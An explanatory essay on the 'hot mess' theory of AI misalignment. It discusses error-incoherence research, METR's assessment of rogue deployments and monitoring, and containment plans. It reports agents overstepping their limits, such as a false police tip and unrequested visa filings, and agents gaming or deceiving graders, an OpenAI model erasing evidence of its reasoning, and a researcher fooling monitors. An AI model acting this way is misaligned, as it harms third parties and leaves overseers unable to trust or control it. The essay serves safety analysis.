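Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose a company needs 100 bolts. One agent always orders 110, and another orders 90 or 110 equally often. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first agent's error is all bias, because it makes the same mistake every time, while the second agent's is all variance, because its orders are right on average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

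The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3 answer most questions at least 30 times. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software repair and safety. In all four areas, errors were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

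The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models made smaller errors, but their consistent error (bias) shrank faster than their inconsistent error (variance). As size increased, the models apparently learned to identify the target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

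Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They don't claim such failures would be harmless. The example in the accompanying blog post is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

A recent case at Anthropic looks more like an accident than a plan. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to create and carry out examples of how to use web pages, found a police page about an unsolved killing and submitted an invented tip through its form. The police system classified the tip as spam. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications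 to the US State Department, which did not consider them because they were incomplete. The agents' failure to complete the applications limited the harm, but it did not stop them from submitting the forms.

### Objections to the hot mess theory

The main objection is that error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that is random, which is a poor guide to danger. If improving a model cuts the bias part of its error from 80 to 1 and the variance part from 20 to 4, its total error falls from 100 to 5, but its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 80%. The improved model is far more dependable at whatever it is trying to do, even though a larger share of its remaining error is random. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, makes the same point using a broken model that always gives the same answer and therefore counts as perfectly coherent.

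The post also disputes what the study shows about model size. Larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family made more consistent errors than smaller ones in four of five groups of questions, and slightly less consistent errors in the hardest group. A small model that makes the same mistake every time may lack ability, so its bias is not evidence for or against its having a goal of its own.

A reply on the researchers' behalf accepted some of this criticism. It said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and conceded that some of their writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". The dispute does not overturn the finding about longer reasoning, which the critic agreed the paper could honestly have reported.

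Hägele and colleagues also cite a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* explained this differently, suggesting that intelligent things act in a wider range of settings, so their behaviour varies more. An amoeba, for example, can't do enough to seem very incoherent.

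Even if capable systems are incoherent, people may not be able to control them. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter observes that humans often sabotage themselves but still decide what happens to gorillas. Gorillas cannot use human inconsistency to restrain people.

The study's tests had clear right answers, so training had not rewarded the models for pursuing the wrong goal. This makes its results less reassuring about populations of agents. Hägele and colleagues worry that where training does reward the wrong goal, the resulting bias would dominate as other errors shrink. Cheating on a test is a failure of this kind, and both the DeepMind mathematics agents and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to deceive their graders.

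Hägele and colleagues also averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. If 25 copies of the agent that orders 90 or 110 bolts averaged their orders, their squared error would fall from 100 to about 4, but copies of the agent that always orders 110 would still order 110. A group that pools its answers may therefore fail more consistently than its members do. The researchers caution that agents acting in the world usually can't average their actions, because they can't reset the world between attempts. They also cite evidence that different models' errors become more alike as models grow more capable, so mixing models may remove less of the shared error in future.

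### METR's evidence that people could regain control

The best evidence for the reassuring side comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. It asked whether agents could start the kind of rogue deployment that worries Cotra, and whether it would survive.

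According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents in February and March plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Part of this conclusion supports the argument from disorder. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A hidden group would need those three abilities most. METR also found that agents often deceived people or exceeded their instructions when given hard tasks, though it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where they had taken extreme measures to gain long-term power. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior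 as They Become More Advanced* describes an OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use certain software, then added code to erase evidence of how it reached its answer.

The rest of METR's case has little to do with errors. The most capable models had to write out their reasoning in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so people or other AI systems could monitor it. This monitoring depends on whether a model needs to write out its reasoning, not on how accurate it is, so even an error-prone model would be harder to monitor if it could reason without writing.

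METR also tested the monitoring itself by having one of its researchers spend several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the monitors, because the monitors could read their reasoning.

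The events of July fit METR's judgement, but they also show that it leaves a lot open, because an active investigation can start only when someone knows there is something to investigate.

METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it does not appear to have repeated the four-company assessment since. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a further exercise from August to October, but that period's assessment of Anthropic dealt with how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the assessment's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the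 evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, though they thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. The review covers risks from automated research at one company, so it neither confirms nor overturns the May judgement about rogue deployments.

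### Observing, correcting and stopping agents that err

Errors help people most by making problems with agents easier to notice. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR also said it could become more worried if it saw much less misbehavior in future models, since they might have learned to avoid detection. People could therefore lose this evidence as models improve, without knowing whether the underlying problem had gone.

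People must also find the evidence among everything else the agents produce. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports a warning from METR president Chris Painter that agents often work too fast and produce too much for people to supervise them in detail. Mistakes can add to the amount people must read, because each failed attempt leaves more text.

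Errors, especially inconsistent ones, can make agents harder to correct. Engineers can study a fault that appears in every run and check at once whether a repair has worked. If a fault appears in one run in 100, they need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about as many clean runs after a repair to be fairly confident that it has gone. Hägele and colleagues note that running a model again often fixes an inconsistent failure, but this replaces the bad answer without removing its cause.

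Agents can also make mistakes when they follow orders to stop. Suppose each of 700 agents obeys such an order 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stop is only about 50%. If each obeys 95% of the time, about 35 will keep going. The compounding-error formula applies here too, but the errors work against the people in charge. Cutting power to the agents' machines avoids the problem because no agent has to cooperate, provided people control all of those machines.

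Someone must also decide to use that control. Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of learning about "rogue behavior" weeks before the Hugging Face attack and failing to shut the agents down, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. OpenAI did intervene in early July, but then restarted the tests.

A containment plan settles some of these decisions in advance, such as which permissions to revoke, who may keep working with the model and when to shut it down completely. Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe AI development, looked for such plans in the public documents of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Most of the companies had not published one, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI scored best, and a spokesperson said the company had a procedure for restricting access, pausing work and shutting a model down, and had already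 used it. The other companies may have private plans, but outsiders can't check whether those would work against agents that have reached someone else's computers.
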